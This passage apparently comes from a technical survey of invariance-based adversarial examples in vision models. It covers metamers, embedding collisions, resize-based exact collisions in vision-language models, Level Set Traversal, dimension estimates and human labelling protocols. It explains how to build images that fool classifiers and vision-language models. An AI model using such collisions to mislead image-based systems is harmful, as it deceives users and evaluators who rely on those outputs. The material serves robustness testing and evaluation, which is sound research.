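| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully invertible network | 29.50% | 11.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.43% | 10.80% |
| VGG19 | 28.70% | 9.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.70% | 7.89% |

Jacobsen and colleagues first tried the attack on a version of the concentric-spheres task with 100 dimensions and radii 1 and 10. The network trained on 500,000 points and classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly.

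They then plotted the network's decisions on two-dimensional slices through the space. On a slice through two random data points, the decisions looked normal. On a slice through a data point and its metamer, any point could be moved from the inner sphere to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. This is better evidence of invariance than a single matched image, because the prediction stays constant over a whole region and doesn't depend on a finely tuned pattern. A second classifier that used only the nuisance variables did not fail on this slice, so the information was present in the network but missing from the logits.

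On MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers looked mostly like image B, the source of the nuisance variables. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any visible content with any set of logits. When they kept one digit's logits fixed and moved its nuisance variables towards those of another digit, the image gradually turned into the second digit. Most of the ImageNet metamers looked fairly natural, though some had coloured artifacts.

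The MNIST network also provides a number. Its logits gave a test error of 0.39%. A separate classifier, trained afterwards on the nuisance variables alone, had an error of 0.34%. The variables that the model ignores were therefore enough to identify the digit, and did so slightly better than the logits. (Jacobsen and colleagues went on to build a training loss that removes this information from the nuisance variables.)

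This comparison is stronger evidence of excessive invariance than the pictures are. A metamer that looks like B differs from B only in its logits, so it may be a sensitivity error relative to B. The 0.34% error was measured on ordinary test digits, without any altered images.

### Are invertible networks a special case?

One could object that an invertible network has to keep all the information in its input, including what the logits don't use. Finding class information in that unused information might then be a consequence of this unusual design. An ordinary network can discard information, and perhaps it discards only what is harmless to lose.

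Jacobsen and colleagues argue that the failure is not limited to invertible networks. The logit-matching attack produced the same kind of failure on ResNet-152, which is not built to be invertible. Earlier work had found that ordinary and invertible residual networks behave similarly at various layers, and that ordinary ones are invertible under mild conditions. On the spheres task, networks of other types had learned to ignore up to 60% of the meaningful input dimensions while classifying almost perfectly.

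The 60% result is the most independent of these because it involves neither an invertible network nor feature matching. However, it comes from an artificial task. ResNet-152 is a realistic classifier, but the attack on it was approximate and may have exploited sensitivity. The objection looks weak overall, though this evidence doesn't show how often an ordinary photo classifier ignores class information that people use.

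### Collisions in current encoders

Pairs of images with the same embedding matter more now that many systems build on the same encoder, because one pair can cause errors in all of them. Salman and colleagues got similar matches with several other vision transformers, including BEiT, Swin and DeiT. A follow-up paper, *Unaligning Everything* (2024), extended the approach to matching any text with any image.

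Some approximate collisions occur without any optimization. "CLIP-blind pairs" are images that differ visibly, for example in orientation, number or viewpoint, but have similar embeddings in CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images and their captions. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that one CLIP model averaged 12.59% accuracy on a benchmark of these pairs, and that aligning it with another encoder, DINOv2, raised this only to 15.56%. Nobody tuned the pixels of these images, so sensitivity to a hidden pattern is unlikely to explain their similar embeddings.

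The embeddings in such pairs are similar but not equal. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) constructed exact collisions in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These collisions occur before the encoder, when software shrinks the image to the model's input size.

Each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted sum of pixels in the larger one. If each were simply the average of two neighbours, raising one neighbour by 20 and lowering the other by 20 would leave the output unchanged. For the common bicubic filter at half size, the smallest such pattern across four neighbouring columns is (1, −3, 3, −1), which can be scaled up to make it more visible. Cakiroglu and colleagues used such patterns to draw marks that change the correct answer. In one pair, the first image contains three marks and the second contains two, but the shrunken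 versions are identical bit for bit.

| Model or control | Pairs with identical preprocessed input |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15 of 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 of 10 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 20 of 20 |
| Controls, such as patterns the resize does not cancel | 0 of 147 |

When tested on 18 of the pairs, the models gave both images in each pair exactly the same scores. Retraining the encoder or prompting the model to re-examine the images can't fix this, because the difference between them never reaches the model.

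However, the construction works only under narrow conditions. It was possible for 17 of the 20 preprocessing setups the researchers examined, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor, and natural images are seldom a suitable size. When the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to fit, they obtained 48 exact pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8. The study proves that exact collisions exist in deployed systems, but it doesn't measure how many everyday errors they cause.

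People who label images usually judge the full-size version, while the model receives a smaller one. Before attributing an invariance error to the encoder, a tester should check whether the two images being compared still differ after preprocessing.

### Settings and pitfalls

The first setting to choose is the layer. A match at an early layer is the strongest result, but Caffenet's early layer was much harder to match. For an encoder, the natural choice is the embedding that other models receive. For a classifier, both the logits and the layer before them are worth trying, since the results can differ. On a version of Caffenet fine-tuned to recognize photographic styles, Sabour and colleagues often failed to match FC7 but easily matched the class scores that the network computes from it.

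The starting image should normally be a clear photograph of another class, because the result then has a good chance of keeping a readable label. Limiting how far the pixels can move from the starting image also helps, and without a limit people have to label every result. Salman and colleagues also matched embeddings starting from random noise, which shows how flexible the method is but gives people nothing to label.

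The distance measure should fit how later models use the representation. Squared distance suits a layer that feeds directly into further layers. Image search often compares only the direction of two embeddings, so cosine similarity, which ignores their length, is more relevant there.

Comparing the remaining distance with distances between real images is a better stopping rule than a fixed number of steps, which indicates little about the quality of the match. Sabour and colleagues, for instance, found that the altered image was much closer to the guide than images of the guide's class typically are to their nearest neighbours.

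Even a close match doesn't prove that the information is gone. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if two images differ at all after a model's preprocessing, some decision rule can distinguish them, so only exact equality guarantees that no model can. The tester should report the remaining distance and run the downstream model on both images. Saving the altered image can also break a match by rounding pixel values to whole numbers. When Cakiroglu and colleagues solved for a cancelling pattern in real numbers and then rounded it, none of 72 attempts gave an exact match, and about 1% of the output values differed.

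A failed search is even easier to misread, because it looks like evidence of safety. Salman and colleagues needed about 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.09 and about 25,000 at 0.001, so a tester who used the smaller rate and gave up after 3,000 steps would have stopped far too early. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source, at least 80% of the distance to the guide remained. The full search on the same network got much closer. For handwritten digits and low-resolution images, they sometimes had to loosen the pixel limit until traces of the guide became visible. A failed search is weak evidence of safety until the tester has tried several step sizes, starting images and layers, and has confirmed that the same code finds matches in a model known to have them.

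A successful match can also be useless as an invariance-based example if the image shows nothing recognizable. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty images whose embeddings match chosen targets in CLIP-style encoders and in DINOv3, a recent encoder trained on images alone. A panel would presumably label such an image "no valid class", which doesn't count as a changed label under the 2020 definition. The match is still a weakness for an image search engine, which could return a blank picture for a query about dogs.

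## Measuring how large a set of inputs a model treats alike

A feature-matched pair doesn't show how many other images share its representation, or whether the two images are isolated points or parts of one large region. To study this, researchers look at a model's *level set*, all the inputs to which the model gives the same confidence for a given class. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and fixing the confidence normally removes only one degree of freedom, leaving a level set with 150,527 dimensions. Researchers can't list all its members, but they can trace paths through it, estimate how widely it spreads, or show some of its members to people.

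### Walking from one photograph towards another

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan et al., 2023) introduced *Level Set Traversal*, an algorithm that moves a source image towards a target image of another class while keeping the model's confidence in the source's class nearly constant. It needs only the network's gradients, whereas metameric sampling needs an invertible network.

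Write $x_s$ for the source, $y$ for its class, $x_t$ for the target and $x$ for the current image, which starts as the source. The correction $r$ starts at zero. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Compute the direction to the target, $\Delta x = x_t - x$.
2. Compute $g$, the gradient of the loss for class $y$ at $x$. This is the direction in which confidence in $y$ falls fastest.
3. Compute how much of $\Delta x$ lies along the gradient, $c = (g \cdot \Delta x) / \lVert g \rVert^2$.
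4. Subtract that part and take a fraction η of what is left, $\Delta x_\perp = \eta(\Delta x - c\,g)$.
5. Update the correction to $r - \epsilon g$, and limit each of its entries to the range from −ε to ε. Moving against the gradient raises the confidence.
6. Set $x_{\text{new}} = x + \Delta x_\perp + r$. If confidence in $y$ is now more than δ below its value for the source, stop and return $x$. Otherwise continue from $x_{\text{new}}$.

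The correction is needed because real loss surfaces curve, so a step of finite size can still lower the confidence. Step 4 would be enough if the loss changed at a constant rate in every direction.

Here is one round with an "image" of two pixels whose values aren't limited to the usual range. The source is at (0, 0), the target at (4, 3) and the gradient is (−1, 2). With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01:

- The direction to the target is (4, 3), and $c = (-4 + 6)/5 = 0.4$.
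- Subtracting $0.4 \times (-1, 2)$ leaves (4.4, 2.2), which is perpendicular to the gradient. A tenth of it is (0.44, 0.22).
- The correction is (0.01, −0.02) before the limit and (0.01, −0.01) after it.
- The new image is (0.45, 0.21), and its distance to the target has fallen from 5 to about 4.5.

To a first approximation, the loss changes by the dot product of the gradient and the step, which is −0.45 + 0.42 = −0.03. A confidence of 0.90 would therefore rise to about 0.93. A tenth of the direct route, (0.4, 0.3), would have raised the loss by 0.2 and cut the confidence to about 0.74.

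On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues used η = 0.01, ε = 0.002, δ = 0.2 and 400 rounds. Each round covers about 1% of the remaining distance, so an unobstructed walk would have about 2% of the distance left at the end. The real walks on a normally trained network got almost as close, because staying off the gradient rules out only one direction in 150,528. Between rounds 100 and 400, the typical difference per pixel value fell from 0.141 to 0.008, where an unobstructed walk would have reached 0.007.

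### From a goose to a terrier

One walk started from a photograph of a goose and moved toward a photograph of a Scottish terrier. The final image clearly shows a dog, but a normally trained ResNet-50 labels every image along the way "goose" with very high confidence. The same happened for every pairing of five pictures, which showed a goose, a Scottish terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver.

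The final image alone is weak evidence of excessive invariance, because labeling a terrier "goose" after a faint pattern is added is a familiar sensitivity error. The image differs from the real terrier photograph by 0.008 per value, an L2 distance of about 3.1 over the whole picture. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that ordinary attacks up to an L2 distance of 3 cut a standard ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 0.13%.

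Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the model's confidence also stays high all along the straight line from the source to the final image, even though the walk itself may bend. They did not see this with ordinary targeted attacks. For 1,000 pairs, they drew a straight line from an image that an attack had pushed into another class to a real image of that class. Median confidence was high at both ends and close to zero in between.

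They conclude that level sets are star-shaped, with straight arms that reach from one source image towards perhaps every image of every other class. If so, training a network to separate particular pairs of classes is unlikely to help, because there are too many arms. The arms seem to end sharply, since confidence drops quickly even slightly past the final image on the line.

Some of this apparent invariance may still be sensitivity to adversarial patterns. The correction adds a small adversarial pattern in every round, so the pattern is tuned along the whole path, whereas an ordinary attack tunes it only at the endpoint. When Balasubramanian and colleagues turned the correction off, the final images stayed visibly different from their targets, differing by 0.093 per value instead of 0.008.

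### Normal and adversarially trained networks

The larger test used four networks and about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five targets. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. The robust networks were adversarially trained at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. LPIPS automatically estimates how different two pictures look to people, with 0 meaning no difference. The triangle column gives the average confidence in the source's class over blends of the source and two final images, sampled at 66 evenly spaced points per triangle.

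| Network | Confidence at the source | Difference from target, per value | LPIPS from target | Average on straight paths | Average over triangles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.046 | 0.219 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

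For ResNet-50, adversarial training makes the confident region much wider. Walk length does not explain the difference, although the robust network's walks end further from their targets and shorter walks give higher triangle averages. When the normal network's walks were stopped after 200 rounds, they were 0.052 per value from their targets, further than the robust network's walks, but the normal network's triangle average was still only 0.70.

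The transformer, DeiT-S, doesn't follow this pattern. Its triangle average falls after adversarial training, roughly in line with its lower confidence at the source, and its final images show visible traces of the source. Balasubramanian and colleagues say that adversarial training demonstrably makes the problem worse, which fits their ResNet-50 results better than their DeiT-S results. Three robust CIFAR-10 networks did keep their confidence within 0.1 of its value at the source over more than 99% of the triangles, compared with 81% for a normal network, but their walks ended much further from the targets.

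No panel labelled any of these images, which hardly matters for a final image that is nearly identical to a photograph of a terrier. But the centre of a triangle is an equal mix of a goose and two other things, and people may well see no valid class in it. The triangle average therefore measures how far the model's confidence extends and can't be read as an error rate.

The method also provides no evidence about robustness within a norm ball, since the walk covers the whole distance between two photographs. It takes fairly little computing time. A batch of 100 images took about 102 seconds on one graphics card, four times as long as a standard 100-step attack. Networks with random or non-differentiable parts need a modified version.

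### Counting dimensions

Level Set Traversal explores the space between chosen photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead sampled from all possible images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For CIFAR-10, they counted an image if the network's confidence in that class was above 90%. To draw a sample, they started with an image of random noise and changed it step by step until the confidence passed that threshold.

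They then measured how many directions the samples spread into. The *participation ratio* starts from the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three equal variances give 3, and variances of 1, 0 and 0 give 1. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

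| Set of images | Participation ratio | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, one class | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, average over classes | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Standard ResNet-50, one class (80% confidence) | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

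A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, was about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the standard network.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The higher the robust accuracy, the lower the dimension, although nobody had trained these networks to reduce it. Almost all the sampled images looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses, classes with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

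They also tested CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a caption, by sampling pictures whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. The participation ratio was over 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and statistically indistinguishable from that for a caption of random letters, so the ratio is little evidence of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. The threshold is also very high. Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple caption, so ordinary bedroom pictures would probably fall outside the set.

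### What the dimension does and doesn't measure

The participation ratio of 3,060 does not depend on the size of the set. Shrinking every sample towards the average by a factor of ten leaves it unchanged. Samples spread evenly through a tiny ball around a single photograph have a participation ratio of 3,072. To infer an enormous volume from the high dimension, we must also assume that the set extends reasonably far in most of those directions.

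A bigger problem is that the sampling starts from uniform noise, which already has a participation ratio of 3,072 because it varies equally in every direction. For the least robust networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from the starting noise to the sampled picture was close to zero, compared with about 512 between two random noise pictures. The samples are therefore nearly identical to the starting noise, so their dimension is high almost automatically. The experiment does show that, for such a network, practically any noise picture is a very short distance from any class, but it leaves open what the set looks like near real photographs.

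These results show that the classes are too broad. But the noise pictures have no valid class, so they aren't invariance-based examples in the strict sense.

The dimension study found that robust networks have lower-dimensional class regions, yet the robust ResNet-50 stays confident over wider triangles. These results can both be true because the dimension study starts from noise, while the triangles lie between photographs. A robust network's class region could be thinner among noise images and still be wider around real ones.

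The studies also use different confidence thresholds. Salvatore and colleagues required 90% confidence from every network, but robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, so the test leaves out the typical image that a robust network gets right. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared confidence with its value at the source image, which is fairer for networks that differ in overall confidence. A lower dimension after adversarial training isn't evidence that excessive invariance has fallen.

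### Matched images from robust networks

Another approach is to look at a network's matched images. Engstrom and colleagues ran feature matching on the layer before the class scores of a ResNet-50, with practically no limit on pixel changes.

With a standard network, the result usually still looked like the starting photograph. With a network adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3, it looked like the photograph whose activations it matched. This also worked when starting from random noise, and for pictures of kinds of objects absent from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the pixel changes, they got a close match on the robust network only when the limit was far above the training radius. Adversarial training had therefore affected the network's behavior well beyond the small distances it covered.

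This is good evidence that robust networks are harder to fool with faint patterns, but weaker evidence that all inputs sharing a representation look alike. Each search finds only one matching image, and a robust network's gradients tend to move the search towards recognizable content. The evidence also consists of example pictures, with no test on people.

Results from Level Set Traversal and feature matching seem to conflict because the methods impose different constraints. Level Set Traversal holds only one class's confidence steady, while feature matching has to reproduce a whole layer of activations. Level Set Traversal produced near-copies of a terrier image that a robust ResNet-50 confidently classifies as a goose. A network can have features that look sensible to people and still make decisions that ignore changes people notice.

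### Asking people what they see

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the missing test on people. They made metamers of photographs by starting from noise and running the search for 24,000 steps. They kept a metamer only if its match to the photograph was much closer than matches between random pairs of training images and the network gave the metamer the photograph's class.

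About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then clicked one of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle or oven. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time, and people scored around 89% or better on ordinary photographs.

People easily recognized metamers from the early layers of all ten standard networks in the first experiments. They recognized fewer from deeper layers and performed near chance on those from the last layers, although the networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and two speech-recognition networks that Feather and colleagues tested with spoken words.

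Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize in every image network tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognize than real photographs. More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognizable metamers, so measuring robust accuracy can't replace this test. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognized the metamers of one much better than those of the other.

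If people can't recognize a metamer as a bear, the layer has lost something that people use to recognize bears. Passing the test is much less informative, because a network that simply copies its input would pass perfectly, since its only metamer is the original photograph. The search may also favour some metamers over others, which makes small differences between networks hard to interpret.

The 16-way choice also lacks a "no valid class" option, so a wrong answer could mean that a bear's metamer looks like a dog or that it looks like nothing recognizable. An unrecognizable picture is more likely for the deepest layers, where people's mistakes showed no reliable pattern and many of the pictures resembled noise. A tester who wants invariance-based examples should add that option and count only metamers that people agree show another class.

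Other networks can do some of the screening before people are involved. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognizable to other networks too, and that recognition by other networks strongly predicted recognition by people. So much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It also found that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognizable, and that metamers become easier to recognize when the search switches between several networks every few steps.

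## Constructing label-changing images inside a norm ball

To contradict a robustness claim made for a norm ball, a tester has to start from a test image and find another image within the claimed radius that people put in a different class. Metamers and level-set walks can't be used for this because they can end anywhere in the space of images. Tramèr and colleagues wrote two automated searches for label-changing images on MNIST, one for the L0 norm and one for L-infinity, and also made some by hand.

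The searches for a small change that gives a digit a new true label do not use the model under test. The tester runs models on the resulting images afterwards. Human labels are expensive, and images built without reference to any model need labelling only once. The drawback is that some images will reveal no error in a particular model, because it correctly switches to the new label. Tramèr and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful when people change their label, regardless of any model's output.

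Both searches slightly rotate or shift training images, because the image of another class closest to a given 8 is probably not in the dataset. A training image of a 3 may be close to the 8 after such a change, and people should still read it as a 3.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 search has seven steps. The source here is an 8.

1. Collect the training images with any other label, leaving out the 20% least typical ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that this filter made the attack succeed more often.
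2. Make transformed copies of each: rotations by up to 20 degrees, shifts by up to 6 pixels in either direction, shears by up to 20% and rescalings by up to 50%.
3. Pick the copy that differs from the source in the fewest pixels.
4. Mark the pixels where that copy and the source differ by more than 0.5.
5. Group the marked pixels into clusters with spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping nearby points.
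6. Build one candidate from each subset of the clusters, by applying only those changes to the source.
7. Rank the candidates with a class-conditional generator, a network trained to produce images of a requested class. It gives each candidate a score for how likely the image is as a member of the new class.

With $x$ for the source, $S$ for the training images of other classes and $T$ for the allowed transformations, the first three steps amount to

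$$x^* = \arg\min_{\hat{x} \in S,\; t \in T} \lVert t(\hat{x}) - x \rVert_0$$

(The appendix of the 2020 paper mixes up its symbols and measures the distance from the wrong image. The 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues has it right.)

The third step takes most of the time. About 43,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images remain after the first step. Whole-pixel shifts alone put each of them in 169 positions, so one source digit requires over 7 million comparisons. The unoptimized code took minutes per digit.

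The later steps remove changes that don't affect the class. For one 8, the nearest copy was a 3, and the differences formed three clusters, only one of which mattered for the class. Three clusters have eight subsets, including the empty one, which leaves the 8 unchanged. One candidate still didn't look like a 3, another did but had unnecessary pixels at the bottom, and the best was a 3 with no unnecessary changes. If the clusters had 18, 9 and 7 pixels and only the first mattered, selecting it alone would cut the change from 34 pixels to 18. On average, this selection step halved the number of changed pixels.

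The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, as Tramèr and colleagues say. It does little harm on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. On a dataset with many grey values, the exact count in the third step would give a difference of 0.01 the same weight as a difference of 1, so a tester should probably apply a threshold before counting.

The search minimizes the number of changed pixels but doesn't stop at a fixed radius. The successful images had a mean of 25.9 changed pixels and a median of 25. A tester checking a claim about a 25-pixel ball must therefore discard the images above that limit, which could be nearly half of the successes.

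### Moving every pixel by at most the radius

Under L-infinity, each pixel has its own allowance, so the search doesn't have to choose which pixels to change. It first restricts the target to classes that had given convincing results. A 1, for instance, always becomes a 7 or a 4. It then looks for a close transformed training image $t$ of such a class and moves every pixel of the source as far towards it as the radius allows:

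$$x'_i = x_i + \max\big(-\varepsilon,\, \min(\varepsilon,\, t_i - x_i)\big)$$

Here are three pixels at two radii, with 0 for black and 1 for white. MNIST digits are white on black.

| Pixel | Source | Target | Result at 0.4 | Result at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background that should become stroke | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Stroke that should become background | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Grey edge of a stroke in both | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

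Only the third pixel reaches its target. At a radius of 0.4, what remains of an erased white stroke is still brighter than a new stroke drawn on black, and at 0.3 it is more than twice as bright. This probably explains much of the difference in success between the two radii. It may also explain why a 1 is a convenient source for a 4, since the change mostly involves adding strokes, and a faint addition is easier to read than a half-erased line. Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of classes were easier to attack than others.

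They also describe a classifier that is useful for checking the whole procedure. It turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above 0.5 white before passing the image to a neural network. Adding the missing strokes of a 4 to a purely black-and-white 1 at a brightness of 0.49, and dimming the original stroke to 0.51, produces an image that people see as a grey 4, but thresholding turns it back into exactly the original 1. Thresholding also recovers the original from every image that the L-infinity search makes from a black-and-white digit at a radius of 0.3 or 0.4. If a tester's code reports that this classifier changed its label on such an image, the code has a bug.

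### Making the images by hand

For the manual version, Tramèr and colleagues built an image editor that changes individual pixels and enforces a norm limit. One of them used it to alter 50 random test digits. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* that the editor is not public. It would be easy to rebuild, though. For L-infinity, it has to keep each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. For L0, it has to count the changed pixels and block any changes beyond the limit.

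The automated search copies one training digit, including details of handwriting that have nothing to do with the class. A person editing by hand can instead change only the parts of the image that affect which digit people see, then look at the result and try again.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits. Half were unmodified MNIST digits, and the rest were randomly selected altered ones. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of its labellers gave it the same new label.

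The unmodified digits served as a control. All labellers agreed on 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. Disagreement about the altered digits is therefore due to the images rather than careless labelling.

| Altered digits | Made by | Published success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 (median of 25 pixels) | search | 55% |
| L-infinity, radius 0.3 | search | 21% |
| L-infinity, radius 0.3 | hand | 26% |
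| L-infinity, radius 0.4 | search | 37% |
| L-infinity, radius 0.4 | hand | 88% |

For L0, the 2020 text reports that 55 of the 100 images got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no consensus, which adds up to 107 rather than 100. The 2019 text gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100. For L-infinity at 0.3, it reports that 14 images got a new label and 74 did not, although its table gives a success rate of 21%.

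A likely explanation is that the 55% and 21% rates count every image whose most common label was new, even if fewer than 70% of people chose it. Both papers use that looser rule when they select images for scoring models. Under the 70% rule, the rates would then be 48% and 14%. The 88% rate for hand-made images explicitly uses the 70% rule, so the advantage of hand editing at 0.4 doesn't depend on a looser rule.

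Neither paper says how many people labelled each image. In 2019, 40 people gave 2,000 labels to 200 altered digits, or about ten per digit. If the same number of labels also had to cover the images added in 2020, each image would have had only five or six. With so few labels, chance can affect whether an image passes the 70% rule. Suppose that 60% of all people would read an image as the new digit and 40% as the old one. The image should fail, but it would pass 38% of the time with ten labellers and 13% of the time with 40.

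### Why the automated rates are lower bounds

A tester wants to know what share of test digits have an image of another class within the radius. Each successful search proves that one digit has such an image, as long as the panel's label is reliable. A failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, because it tried only changes that move the source towards one transformed training digit, and the ball contains vastly more images.

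At a norm bound of 0.4, the search changed the label of 37% of digits, while a person editing by hand changed 88%. If the two random samples are comparable, the search failed on more than half of the digits that could be changed. Sampling error is too small to explain this gap, since the editor succeeded on 44 of 50 digits, which puts their true rate between about 76% and 94%.

The case is weaker at 0.3, where the rates of 26% by hand and 21% by search are too close to distinguish with 50 and 100 images and may follow different counting rules. The similar rates don't show that the search finds nearly everything at this radius, because the manual rate is also a lower bound. It measures what one person achieved with one editor, and someone more skilled or patient might do better.

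A weak search for label-changing images makes the radius look safer than it is, just as a weak sensitivity attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Reporting only the automated search's success rate would understate how often the norm ball contains an image of another class.

### How the construction can fail

Many altered digits keep their old label, and others are too ambiguous to use. In 2019, no label reached 70% agreement for 18 of the 100 L0 images and 12 of the 100 L-infinity images at 0.3. Some of these images may look equally like two digits and others like no digit, but the published counts don't separate the two cases.

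Unnecessary changes cause a less visible problem. People may still give a new label to an image with ten needlessly changed pixels, but those pixels can put it outside the claimed norm ball. They also weaken the attack on the model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if two images both change people's label, the one with less distortion is expected to change a model's output less often.

The transformations can also change a digit's label before the comparison. A digit enlarged by 50% and shifted by six pixels can lose a stroke at the edge of the image. Tramèr and colleagues assume that transformed digits keep their labels, and they use the human study to check this assumption and drop the exceptions.

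The search picks the one copy out of millions that looks most like the source, so testing a random sample of transformed digits isn't enough. If the source is an 8, the search would select a 3 so distorted that it resembles an 8. Labelling errors that are rare overall can therefore be common among the selected copies. A tester should have people label both random transformed digits and the ones the search selects.

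*INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, has a good procedure for the random sample. For each type of supposedly harmless alteration, three people who didn't know the original answers reviewed 200 altered items. They first judged whether the question was still answerable, then chose an answer. Most types of alteration preserved the label in 99.5% to 100% of cases, while misleading captions did so in 94.5%. Even with no errors in 200 items, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

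When Rauter and colleagues reused the published algorithm, they asked ten people to label 500 automatically made images, took the most common answer for each, and concluded that the algorithm doesn't determine the labels correctly. They describe the algorithm's label as that of the "starting input", which is ambiguous, but people have to supply the labels under either reading. If the phrase means the source digit, a successful attack is supposed to make that label wrong. If it means the transformed training digit, their finding shows that many attacks failed or produced something else.

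Finally, the search works only where pixel distance is related to content. MNIST digits are centred, nearly black and white, and drawn on an empty background, so a shifted 3 can differ from an 8 by only a few dozen pixels. Two photographs of different animals usually differ almost everywhere, and rotating one won't bring it close to the other. Finding label-changing perturbations of photographs takes a different kind of search. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to find small perturbations that strongly disrupt people's category judgements.

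### What to log

For each attempt, including the failures, a tester should record:

- the source image, the training image it was matched with, both labels and the exact transformation, because the success rate depends on the pair of classes
- the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances, measured on the saved file, since rounding can push a pixel just past the limit
- the clusters that went into the image and its generator score, or for hand-made images the editor and the time spent
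- every individual vote, including "no valid class", with an anonymous code for the labeller

The individual votes matter most because anyone can use them to recalculate the success rate under the 70% rule or the most-common-label rule, without confusing the 55% and 48% figures. Tramèr and colleagues released their code, a notebook that loads the finished images, and the labels that people gave. A tester with an MNIST model can start from these images before building new ones.

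*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for running the panel. Participants labelled 1,008 generated pictures on which robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. The software gave each participant the pictures that the fewest people had seen so far, and in the final data every picture had exactly ten votes. Each session of 168 pictures included five obvious photographs as attention checks and ended with 30 repeated pictures to test whether participants gave the same answers twice. Participants also reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

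Reznik and colleagues set their exclusion rules in a pilot and then applied them unchanged, which removed 4 of 64 participants. The rules combined measures of very fast answers, failed attention checks, inconsistent answers to repeated items and long runs of the same answer. They also estimated how well other participants' votes predict each person's answer, which gives a realistic upper limit on how well any model could do.

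Labelling on this scale is cheap. Participants earned $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, so ten votes on one picture cost roughly 24 cents before any platform fees. But each person had to choose between two given categories. For label-changing digits, participants need to be offered all ten digits and a "no valid class" option, or they will label a half-erased 8 as a 3.

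## Scoring robust and certified models against human labels

Tramèr and colleagues score a model only on the altered digits to which people gave a new label, counting how often the model gives that label too. If an 8 has become a 3, only the answer 3 counts. A model that always gives the original label scores 0%, and one that guesses at random among the ten digits scores about 10%.

An answer of 5 also counts as wrong, although the model reacted to the change. Such an answer isn't an invariance error under the 2020 definition, so 100% minus the score is only an upper limit on the share of invariance errors. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by reporting how often each model gives the new label, the old label, or any other label.

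### Agreement with people beside ordinary robust accuracy

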